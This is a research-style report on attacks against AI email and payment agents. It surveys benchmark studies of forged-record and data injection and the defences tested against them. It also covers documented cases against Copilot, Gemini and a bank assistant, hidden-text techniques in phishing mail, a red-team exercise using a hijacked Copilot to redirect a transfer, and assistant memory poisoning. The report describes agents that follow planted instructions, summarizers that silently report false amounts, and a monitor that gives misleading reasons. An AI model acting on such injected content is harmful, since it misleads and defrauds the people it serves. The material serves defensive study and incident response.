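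|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Success rates on JSON ranged from 31.3% to 43.3%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Only 15 of the JSON cases were emails, so the results reflect how models read structured records in general.

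The attack succeeded less often when the forged record was incomplete, but it didn't depend on correct punctuation. Success on JSON fell to between 11.8% and 20.0% with fragments that did not form a whole record. On GPT-5.2, success stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% with different punctuation, including marks that JSON doesn't use for this purpose.

This makes the attack hard to stop by removing suspicious characters. Stripping a wide range of punctuation from untrusted fields cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less, but it damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths. Correct answers fell to about 70% when there was no attack. Adding a random code to every field name worked just as well against the attack and reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. On web pages, random identifiers worked only while they stayed secret. If the attacker had the right one,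 60% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

### Results in the AgentDojo test environment

The researchers then moved to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used simulation for testing agents against prompt injection. It has four environments with invented data: an office workspace with email, a calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent can call functions that read and change this data, but no real money moves.

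Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the bank environment, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The tester inserts the attack into content that an outsider could have written, such as the body of an email. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900.

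After each run, a program checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because the attack might deceive it too.

Models have become much better at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a version of the test, lists an attack success rate of 47.7% for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 7.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction injections against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and only 0.2% succeeded. However, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) criticises AgentDojo and similar tests for weak attacks and flawed measures of success. The 0.2% figure shows that GPT-5.2 resists well-known attacks, but a determined attacker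 might do better.

Choi and colleagues also wrote 108 data attacks for the same environments. With GPT-5.2 and no added defence, 49.1% of them succeeded. They then repeated the test with different defences:

| Defence | How it works | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
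| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds a code that the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with a set of rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on actions | 0% |

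Instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these defences. The input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks, which contained no commands for it to find.

AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the data attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14. It gave unrelated reasons for the other 13, which could have led a reviewer to look in the wrong place.

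Strict CaMeL stopped every data attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. It completed 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Most of the attacks that got past the random names added a whole false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history the agent was adding up. The bug that dropped labels during extraction affected the result for normal CaMeL, so a corrected version might do better.

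Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw part of this in 2024. They tested a defence that limits the agent to the functions its task requires, and noted that it fails when those functions are enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of their cases. An agent needs `send_money` to pay the timber invoice, and the fraudster's attack requires no other function. They also warned that keeping the planning model away from outside data would not stop an attack that only altered the result of a tool call.

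The 49.1% figure comes from one model and 108 attacks that the researchers designed, only nine of which took place in the simulated bank. All the attacks also depended on the model misreading its input. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would pay a fraudster's account.

### When nothing needs forging

An intruder in the sawmill's mailbox doesn't need the model to misread anything. The altered invoice comes from the sawmill's real account, so the sender field is true, and the model can interpret every field correctly. In the notation above, the attacker replaces the untrusted data *U* with *U*′, which differs only in the account number. The agent's output is then:

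LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U*′))

The model has not confused one type of input with another, so there is no second expression to compare this with. Even if future models never mistook a forged record for a real one, which would bring the 49.1% down to zero, they could still pay this invoice.

Several of the defences in the table also do not help against this attack. Random field names protect the sender field from forgery, but here the sender is genuine. An input filter finds no command or imitation record. If the clerk has told the agent to accept bank details only from the sawmill's address, the altered invoice satisfies that rule.

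Strict data-flow tracking could still block the payment, because Choi and colleagues class the body of an email as untrusted no matter who sent it. But the account number on a genuine invoice also comes from an email body, so the policy would block that payment too. If the company relaxes the policy for known suppliers, it will also allow payment of the altered invoice. The company needs another way to decide which account numbers the agent may use.

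An intruder in the furniture maker's mailbox undermines the division between trusted and untrusted data. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can send content to the mail service but can't act as the user. Under that assumption, an agent can reasonably trust a message from the clerk's address. But an intruder with the clerk's password can send such a message, perhaps a note telling a colleague that the sawmill confirmed its new account by phone. If the agent finds the note while checking the invoice, the sender field will correctly show the clerk's address, and the agent will have a second source that supports the false account number.

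## Prompt injection by email: what has been demonstrated and what has been seen in use

Most of the evidence that an email can steer an AI agent comes from security researchers who attacked test accounts. Each demonstration shows what an attack could do to one product at one time. Since 2025, email-filtering companies have also found text written for AI models in messages sent by criminals. These messages show what attackers try, but rarely whether it works.

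### The Copilot bank-details demonstration

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails, files and chat messages. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity showed that an email from a stranger could make Copilot give the wrong bank details for a supplier. According to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), the victim did not have to open the email, because Copilot searches the mailbox by itself.

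Bargury's Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, show how the attack worked. A user asks Copilot for the bank details of a company called TechCorp Solutions. Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context with the question. One of these passages comes from the attacker's email. It is worded like an ordinary answer to the question, so the search is likely to find it, and it gives the attacker's Swiss account number. The email also contains an instruction to use only this passage, and Copilot answers with the attacker's account number.

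The attack combines data injection with instruction injection. The passage supplies the false value, and the instruction is needed because the mailbox probably also contains the correct one. If the clerk at the furniture maker asked for the sawmill's bank details, Copilot would find years of invoices listing the account ending in 3086, and the attacker would need to keep that account out of the answer. Zenity Labs (2024) adds that an attacker can manipulate the references Copilot shows with its answer, which a careful user might otherwise follow back to the suspicious email.

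The attacker had to guess roughly what the user would ask. Copilot only answered the question, so a person still had to make the payment. The account number on the slide fails the IBAN checksum (the remainder is 9), but a real fraudster would use a real bank account. This attack needed no access to the victim's email account, whereas several of Bargury's other demonstrations started from a hijacked one (Fortune, 2024).

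Zenity had reported the attack to Microsoft. On 11 August 2024, a few days after the talk, Zenity Labs wrote that Microsoft's security controls did not block or detect it, and that the two companies were still working on mitigations. Neither company seems to have published a fix for this specific attack.

Microsoft has fixed related flaws in Copilot. *Microsoft vulnerability that could enable data theft is now patched* (Alger, 2024) describes one that let attackers steal data using invisible characters. Another, called EchoLeak, required no click from the victim. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft took five months to address it, partly because its first fix, in April 2025, was incomplete.

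Both flaws exposed private data. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of later attacks on Copilot, explains that most mitigations restrict how data can leave the system, because no fix reliably stops the injection itself. Such restrictions would do little against a false account number, because the attacker doesn't need to extract data from Copilot if the user reads the number in the chat and pays.

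### A false warning in Gemini and a two-cent transfer to Bunq

In July 2025, 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, published a similar attack on Google's Gemini. According to IT Brew (2025), the attacker hides a command in an email in white, zero-size type. When the recipient clicks "summarize this email", Gemini adds a false warning to the summary that gives the phone number of a fake support line. For payment fraud, a false phone number could be as useful as a false account number, since a cautious clerk might call it to check the bank details.

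In the next example, the injection arrived in a bank payment rather than an email. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant in the app of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer two cents (one cent according to a caption) and wrote an injection into the payment's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched this payment along with the others, followed the text in the description, and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

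The test did not move any of the customer's money or change an account number, but it affects a check that might otherwise protect the timber payment, in which an agent compares the invoice with past payments in the bank's records. An intruder in the mailbox can't edit those records, but anyone who knows the account number can add a line to them by sending a cent. The bank's software fills in the amount and the other party's account, so these remain useful for the comparison, but the sender, who may be a stranger, writes the description.

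Bunq's assistant already had filters against prompt injection. According to Blue41, they caught a crude attempt but missed a version that blended in with ordinary transaction data. The companies discussed keeping unnecessary descriptions away from the model, separating data from instructions, restricting links in the assistant's answers and monitoring its behaviour. Blue41 says the bank's chosen fixes resolved the problem. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI assistants and has published the only public account of the test.

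### How an email hides text from its reader

A person and a model can get different messages from the same email because they receive it in different forms. Most emails are written in HTML, the code used for web pages. A person sees only what the mail program displays from that code. Software that passes an email to a model often sends the code itself, or all the text inside it, including parts the mail program would not display.

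Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, lists four methods that the email-security company Barracuda often finds:

- comments in the HTML, which mail programs don't display
- styling that makes text invisible, for example by shrinking it to nothing or matching it to the background
- text in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters to a person but that many models can read
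- characters that have no width on the screen

Another method uses the "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. These characters mirror the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, but most programs don't display them. A sentence written in tag characters is therefore usually invisible to a person, though a model that receives the raw text may still be able to decode it.

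In August 2026, Ben Gibney of the security company Forcepoint measured the effect of invisible text on an email summarizer. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the test, which used a simple summarizer that Gibney built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The summarizer processed two emails ten times each. The emails looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained 472 invisible characters with a false invoice amount, a false date and an instruction not to mention the notice.

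| The summary... | Clean email | Email with invisible text |
|---|---|---|
| gave the false amount of 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| gave the false date | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| named the person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| gave the deadline in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary mixed the two versions or mentioned a conflict, so someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to check the email.

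Gibney tested an easy target, an unprotected summarizer that merged the email's headers and body into one block of text. The test used a single message and the model's least random setting, so its ten identical results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. The test shows how complete the deception can be once an injection works, but not how often one would work on a commercial product.

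### Emails from real attackers

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) reported real attacks that hid prompts for AI assistants inside harmless-looking emails. Many later examples instead targeted the AI models that check incoming mail for fraud. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from 6 September 2025, in which invisible text told the model to classify the message as benign. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* covers a phishing email to a Gmail user in which a researcher found text that closely resembled a prompt but could not rule out that it was meaningless filler.

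A more elaborate attempt came from compromised business accounts. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes emails with small print far below a fake request to review a document. The small print imitated the information that a browser gives its built-in assistant about open tabs, then continued in the first person, as if the model were describing its own rules. This resembles the forged metadata that Choi and colleagues tested, though here the attacker apparently wanted a security scanner to overlook a phishing link. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, whose software flagged the emails.

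By October 2026, some attackers were sending emails with instructions for the recipient's own AI assistant. Mascellino reports on a campaign, analysed by Barracuda, in which each email carried a password-protected attachment for the person and an invisible prompt for the assistant. If the person ignored the email, the assistant's summary might still present it as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. This resembles the fraud against the furniture maker, except that the clerk would read the false change in the assistant's words. Mascellino identifies no victim or loss, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

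### The October 2026 invoice campaign

On 22 October 2026, Sublime observed an invoice fraud with a hidden instruction for an AI agent able to take actions. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on Sublime's findings. The visible part was typical of invoice fraud. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of their own company. They attached an invoice for about $88,000 from a North American cybersecurity firm, offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and included a made-up earlier conversation.

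The sender hid the instruction in two ways, by writing it in tag characters and by placing it inside HTML with invisible styling. The sender asked the agent to forward the email, with the PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company, but did not ask it to pay anything or change any number.

If the controller's agent had forwarded the invoice, the accounts department would have received it from the controller's real address, much as if an intruder had sent it from that mailbox. That could have helped an outsider's invoice get past whoever handles payments. A rule that stopped the agent from sending mail outside the company would not have prevented this. But the fraudster was probably guessing the accounts department's address, and the email would have bounced if the company had never set that address up.

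No agent is known to have followed the instruction. Sublime tested the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report the message. None of these responses is a successful attack, because repeating an instruction in a summary is not carrying it out.

Outside email, a prompt injection has moved real money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that an attacker posted a prompt in Morse code on the social network X. Two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, then transferred cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. The case shows that such attacks can work outside laboratories, although these agents could make a transfer in response to a public post and so had much weaker safeguards than most accounts departments.

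### How common the attacks are

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that most of the prompt injections they saw in email tried to make a security system misjudge a malicious message. They put injections "in headline form", which tell a model to do something forbidden, at less than 1%. Attacks on agents that manage a mailbox were mostly demonstrations, and Bertiger and Wescott expected few real ones until such agents became normal. A month later, Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all the injections they had been seeing tried to get a benign verdict from AI security tools.

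Sublime uses the term "prompt injection" broadly. One of Bertiger and Wescott's examples is a fake cloud-storage notice with invisible text from an Adidas newsletter, and another contains a passage from a romance novel. Neither passage contains instructions. The attackers hoped the added text would make the message look more like ordinary mail to a filter, which is an old spam technique. A report that prompt injection in email is rising could mean only that more spammers are padding their messages.

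Microsoft researchers looked for hidden prompts with a rule that detected emails containing Unicode tag characters. The first version kept catching emails with the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emojis, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless, including messages from people testing the technique.

On 9 February 2026 the number of flagged emails jumped from roughly 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The researchers found no instructions for an AI model in a sample of them. Fraudsters offering business loans had put a single invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would miss it. These emails made up about 96% of the flagged volume, which stayed high until mid-May. Microsoft says that other layers of its protection, such as checks on the sender's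 reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

Invoice fraudsters also use invisible characters. IRONSCALES, another email-security company, described a fake invoice thread with invisible characters between all the letters of the body. Counting emails with invisible characters as attacks on AI agents would have misclassified nearly all of these emails.

The low figures are fairly credible, since Sublime and Microsoft both sell protection against prompt injection and gain nothing by understating the threat. But the figures may miss some attacks. A victim whose assistant gave a false summary might never find out, especially if the hidden text told the assistant not to mention it. The Sublime figures also date from before October. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* still describes the attack as fairly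 new and rapidly evolving. One confirmed campaign against agents that can act is not enough to establish a trend.

None of these counts includes the altered timber invoice, which contains no command for a filter to detect. If an agent paid it, the company would probably report an ordinary business email compromise, and the FBI's totals would not show that software had read the message. The number of injections in email is therefore a poor measure of how often agents act on false account numbers.

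### A false value in plain sight

The usual advice is to strip invisible text before an email reaches the model. Gibney recommends passing on only the text that the user would see. Microsoft suggests removing tag characters and other invisible characters, and its own filters can also read the text from an image of the message. These measures take little effort, and legitimate emails rarely contain anything they would remove. Removing the tag characters would have deleted the instruction in the October campaign and left the fake invoice for the controller to judge.

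Stripping does not remove the false account number from the timber invoice, because the number appears in normal type and the agent needs that line to do its job.

Forcepoint tested this in September 2026 with a second set of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that Gibney's team created six emails with forged thread content. The content was in plain view in some, below 30 blank lines in others and hidden in the rest. It could alter the summary even without hidden text or anything that resembled a command. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, adds that the team made 60 runs and that false amounts and dates appeared in the summaries.

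Hidden text can make an attack easier to detect. Microsoft says tag characters are so rare in normal mail that their presence is a strong warning sign, and Sublime used them as one of its signals in the October campaign. A fraudster who changes only the account number gives a filter no such signal.

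## An intruder who can use the mailbox owner's assistant

In the email attacks described so far, the fraudster plants text or a false value and hopes that the agent reads it. An intruder who has taken over an account with a built-in assistant can ask the assistant for help directly. The assistant treats whoever is logged in as its user, so the intruder doesn't need prompt injection.

An intruder with the password of the furniture maker's clerk could spend days reading old threads about planks to work out which payments are coming up, or might find out by asking the clerk's assistant one question.

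### Barracuda's exercise

The email-security company Barracuda tested this with its red team, which attacks systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (4 August 2026) describes each step. The team started with control of one employee's email account and used Microsoft's Copilot, though Barracuda says the method applies equally to other assistants.

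The team first got Copilot to create a mailbox rule that moved sign-in alerts to the Deleted Items folder, so the employee would not see a warning about an unfamiliar login. The team then asked Copilot about the company's structure and the employee's current conversations. The employee had an ongoing email thread with the chief executive, whom the team targeted next. Copilot drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, and the team added a link disguised as an invoice.

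The link led the chief executive to the real login page through an intermediate server. The server captured the session token, which a service uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. With the token, the team could open the chief executive's account without multi-factor authentication, the extra login step meant to make a stolen password useless.

In the new account, the team hid the sign-in alerts again and asked Copilot for an overview of recent financial emails. Within seconds, Copilot listed invoices and upcoming transfers with their amounts. One, a $247,500 wire transfer for a county contract, was awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted an email to the finance team in the chief executive's usual tone. The email named the transfer and asked them to update the recipient's bank details before approving it. According to Barracuda, the finance team did so and sent the money.

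As with the timber invoice, the payment was already due and only the destination changed. The request came from the real account of someone with authority over the payment, so the red team did not have to alter a document. To hide the fraud, the red team set up a rule that redirected new messages from the finance team to an outside address, where it could answer any questions as the chief executive. Finally, it used Copilot to find the messages about the fraud and deleted them.

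Barracuda's conclusion that assistants make such attacks dramatically faster is plausible, but the company did not measure the difference. The only timing it reports is "within seconds" for the financial overview, and it did not repeat the attack without Copilot for comparison.

Barracuda calls the exercise a "controlled proof-of-concept" and a "simulation", and no company lost $247,500. Some details look like jokes. The outside address contained the name of a fictional start-up from the sitcom *The Office*, and the county in the contract is where the series is set.

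Some coverage made the test sound like a real theft. Eftsure's article is headlined *A hacked inbox's own AI assistant helped steal $247,500*, although the text mentions a controlled test. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft Copilot Accounts Compromised for CEO Impersonation and Fraud* lists "$247,500 stolen" among its main points before it mentions a proof of concept. Barracuda's own webinar notice, *The Ultimate Insider Threat* (2026), added to this impression by promising "a real-world attack chain".

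The exercise is good evidence that the steps can work together, but little evidence of how often they would. The attack needed the chief executive to click a link and the finance team to change bank details without phoning anyone. Barracuda doesn't say who played these parts or what they knew. It also sells products that it says would have caught the attack.

### The 2024 demonstrations

Bargury's team at Zenity had shown parts of this two years earlier. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists three demonstrations that began from a hijacked account, as well as the one in the previous section, where the false bank details came from an outsider's email.

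Two of the demonstrations were about phishing. In one, a researcher prompted Copilot by hand to write a single convincing message. In the other, a tool found the account owner's latest exchange with each person they worked with and had Copilot write a reply in the owner's style. The tool could also pick out the owner's closest contacts and most useful documents. In the third demonstration, Copilot revealed sensitive content despite Microsoft's data-protection controls and, according to Zenity, left no trace of the access.

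*Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) pointed out that these were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Barracuda's exercise went further than Zenity's by following the attack through to a payment, but it did not try to bypass the account's access limits.

### Search, style and permissions

The assistant most clearly helps an intruder by making search faster. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) explains that intruders used to look through files by hand or with scripts, which was slow and left a trail that a security team could notice. Copilot can search everything the account's owner can open and answers in plain language.

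The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an incident in which an intruder got into an accounting employee's account on 20 May 2024, looked around on 22 May and, by the end of 23 May, had changed the bank details in a pending invoice and redirected the money. An assistant might have cut the search to minutes, but an intruder who finds no suitable payment still has to wait for one. In Barracuda's exercise, a large transfer happened to be pending already.

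Criminals can also search quickly without the owner's assistant. Sethumadhavan's *Evil Token* describes a phishing kit that criminals used in a large campaign against Microsoft 365 accounts in 2026. Their software used stolen logins to list emails, copy data and create mailbox rules, often within minutes of the break-in. It worked through the interface that Microsoft provides for other programs, so a company that turned off Copilot would still face fast intruders.

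Writing in the owner's style is a smaller change. An intruder could always copy phrases from sent mail, but doing it well takes effort and a good command of the language. With an assistant, a fraudster who writes poor English can send a finance team the kind of short, blunt email it usually gets from its chief executive, so the writing is less likely to expose the fraud. It is hard to know how much style matters, though. The finance team in Barracuda's exercise received a message from the right address about a real pending transfer, and might have believed it in any style.

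Whether the intruder gains new permissions depends on the assistant. Barracuda concluded that the main risk is faster use of the privileges the intruder already has, rather than new ones. That fits an assistant that can open only what its user can open, although it may find a forgotten folder that the intruder would never have found. But Lazzaro reports that in the 2024 demonstrations, Bargury worded requests so that Copilot passed on information the user had no permission to view. Microsoft may since have fixed this failure of Copilot's controls.

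An email agent that can act in other systems poses a bigger problem. Suppose the clerk's accounting program has its own password, which the intruder doesn't know. If the clerk's agent has a standing connection to that program, the intruder can still ask the agent to change the sawmill's bank account in the supplier list or prepare a payment. Barracuda did not test this, since people changed the bank details in its exercise, but it follows from how such agents work. A company can avoid it by giving the agent read-only access to the supplier list.

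### How much of this is new

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reported for CyberScoop on a post by three NCSC officials, who had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used AI agents to search all of a target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession. None of the weaknesses was new, and the officials wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They also said the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

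The officials' argument also applies to most of Barracuda's exercise, although they were not writing about hijacked mailboxes. Intruders were hiding alerts, imitating executives and redirecting payments long before they had AI assistants. Barracuda agrees that the attack "is not fundamentally new". IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* reports similar advice from Avulov, a Barracuda researcher, who said defenders should use their existing monitoring data and detect break-ins as quickly as possible.

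One of the NCSC's reassurances applies less well here. Martin reports that the agents' activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. An intruder who asks Copilot about upcoming payments is much less noisy, because the mailbox owner might ask the same thing. Barracuda notes that its request avoided the suspicious searches and bulk downloads that could have exposed an intruder. Defenders can still look for the unfamiliar login and the new mailbox rules.

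The NCSC has since become more worried about AI's hacking ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability". Better AI hacking could lead to more break-ins, but it doesn't change what an intruder can do with an assistant afterwards.

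### What outlasts a password reset

Many assistants have a memory, where they keep facts and instructions between conversations. Microsoft (2026) explained in a February post that this can include the user's preferences, details of key contacts and rules the user wants the assistant to follow. Memory gives intruders a new place to plant a false fact or an unauthorised instruction, an attack known as memory poisoning. The assistant then treats what they planted as something the user wanted.

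Suppose an intruder in the clerk's email account tells the assistant to remember that the sawmill's bank account number now ends in 7741. The clerk notices a strange login and changes the password, which locks the intruder out but leaves the memory in place. When the clerk next asks for the sawmill's bank details, the assistant may answer 7741, even though no email in the mailbox contains that number. A saved instruction could do similar damage, for example by making the assistant treat a lookalike domain as the sawmill's own.

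The evidence that people poison assistants' memories in practice comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts intended to change an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and law. Most of the companies had put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

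All of these companies were real businesses promoting themselves. The prompts didn't always work, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. The study shows that outsiders try to write to assistants' memories, but it contains no case of a criminal leaving false bank details in one.

An intruder in the account would have an easier job than those companies, because the intruder can type the request directly. In a June post, Microsoft (2026) described how it protects Copilot's memory. Filters remove injected instructions before anything is saved, and another check compares the change with what the user intended. These protections are useful against outsiders but seem unlikely to stop someone logged in as the user, since the request would look like the user's own.

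The June post also describes a hypothetical delayed attack. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant processes it without doing anything unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Microsoft says the scenario reflects patterns from real research. An intruder could leave such a document in a hijacked mailbox, so the attack might not change the assistant's memory until a week after the password reset.

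An intruder can also keep access to mail by older methods. A forwarding rule keeps sending mail to the intruder until someone removes it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such rules can cover outgoing as well as incoming messages. Sethumadhavan reports that the attackers in the EvilToken campaign registered new devices within minutes to keep long-term access. Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* notes that resetting the main password does not revoke app passwords, which some older programs use to log in.

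A changed supplier record may do the most damage, because it is stored outside the mailbox, where nobody cleaning up the email account would see it. If the furniture maker's supplier list now shows the sawmill's account as ending in 7741, every later payment to the sawmill can go to the fraudster. When the sawmill sends its next genuine invoice, with the account ending in 3086, an agent that compares the invoice with the list will flag the real number as suspicious.

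### Recovering the account

The company should lock the intruder out completely before cleaning up, or the intruder can undo the work. Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, advises signing out of all sessions after changing the password. Advice on Microsoft's question-and-answer site adds two easily missed checks, one for phones or other devices the intruder may have registered for multi-factor authentication, and one for apps that can keep reading the account because they have the user's consent.

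After that, an investigator has to look in several places:

| Where to look | What the intruder may have left or changed |
|---|---|
| Access to the account | Open sessions, app passwords, unfamiliar authentication methods or devices, apps with permission to read mail, administrator rights |
| Mail settings | Rules that move, delete or forward messages; forwarding to outside addresses |
| Stored mail | Missing messages, altered copies of old invoices, documents with hidden instructions |
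| The assistant's memory | Facts, contacts or instructions that the owner doesn't recognise |
| The assistant's activity | Requests that the owner didn't make; messages, rules or records that the assistant created |
| Supplier and payment records | Bank details that changed after the break-in; pending, scheduled and completed payments |
| Other people's accounts | Colleagues and suppliers who received messages from the intruder, especially anyone who clicked a link |

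The investigator should save copies of the logs and suspicious entries before deleting anything. The search should go back to the first suspicious login, which may be well before anyone noticed the fraud. Someone then has to use a channel outside the mailbox to confirm any bank details that changed in that period.

Copilot users can view and delete saved memories in its settings. Microsoft's June post says that the company's security tools also record when a memory changes, in a field called `MemoryUpdated`, and that investigators can search for AI-related data with the tools they already use for email. If a memory changed during a suspicious login, the intruder probably changed it. But Microsoft describes as a goal a complete trail from the original content to the memory and its later effects.

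A clean log also doesn't prove that nothing happened. In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Schwartz (2024) reports Bargury's claim that attackers could use Copilot to find and extract data without producing logs. Microsoft has since added logging, but someone investigating an older break-in may find no record of what the intruder asked.

After a takeover, the investigator should read the list of memories in the assistant's settings and compare it with the logs. Asking the assistant whether its memory contains anything odd is less reliable, because the intruder's saved instructions may affect the answer. Microsoft's February post suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its references. This can expose a crude attempt, but the saved instructions may affect that answer too.

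## How well agents notice a changed detail

The furniture maker's agent could compare the sawmill's new invoice with older ones and find that the account numbers differ. Researchers have tested whether agents make comparisons like this without being told to. Most of the tests use false claims or hidden commands rather than altered invoices, but a few involve payment details. In those, a capable agent caught the false value when other records contradicted it, but accepted it when the attacker had changed those records too.

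### The ClawSafety tests

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces, mainly using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers with a model of their choice. Each agent had 50 to 60 files, including emails, chat logs and meeting notes. During a 64-turn conversation with a user, the agent encountered the attack at around turn 46, after reading most of the files.

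The benchmark has 120 cases, eight for each combination of field of work and attack channel. The five fields are software, finance, healthcare, law and IT operations. The three channels are an email from a trusted sender, a web page, and a skill file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. The attacker wants the agent to leak data, alter a file, accept a false destination, forward login details or delete files. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action.

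The researchers tested five models on OpenClaw, an agent framework (software that connects a model to its tools). They also tested one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other frameworks. They ran each case three times in each of these seven set-ups, for a total of 2,520 runs. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on OpenClaw.

| Model | Email | Web page | Skill file | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
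| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |

Email attacks succeeded in 18 of 40 cases with Sonnet 4.6 and 30 of 40 with GPT-5.1. These rates don't show how often such emails would work in practice, because the researchers kept rewriting the attacks until they got past the models' defences. The models are also no longer the newest; Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

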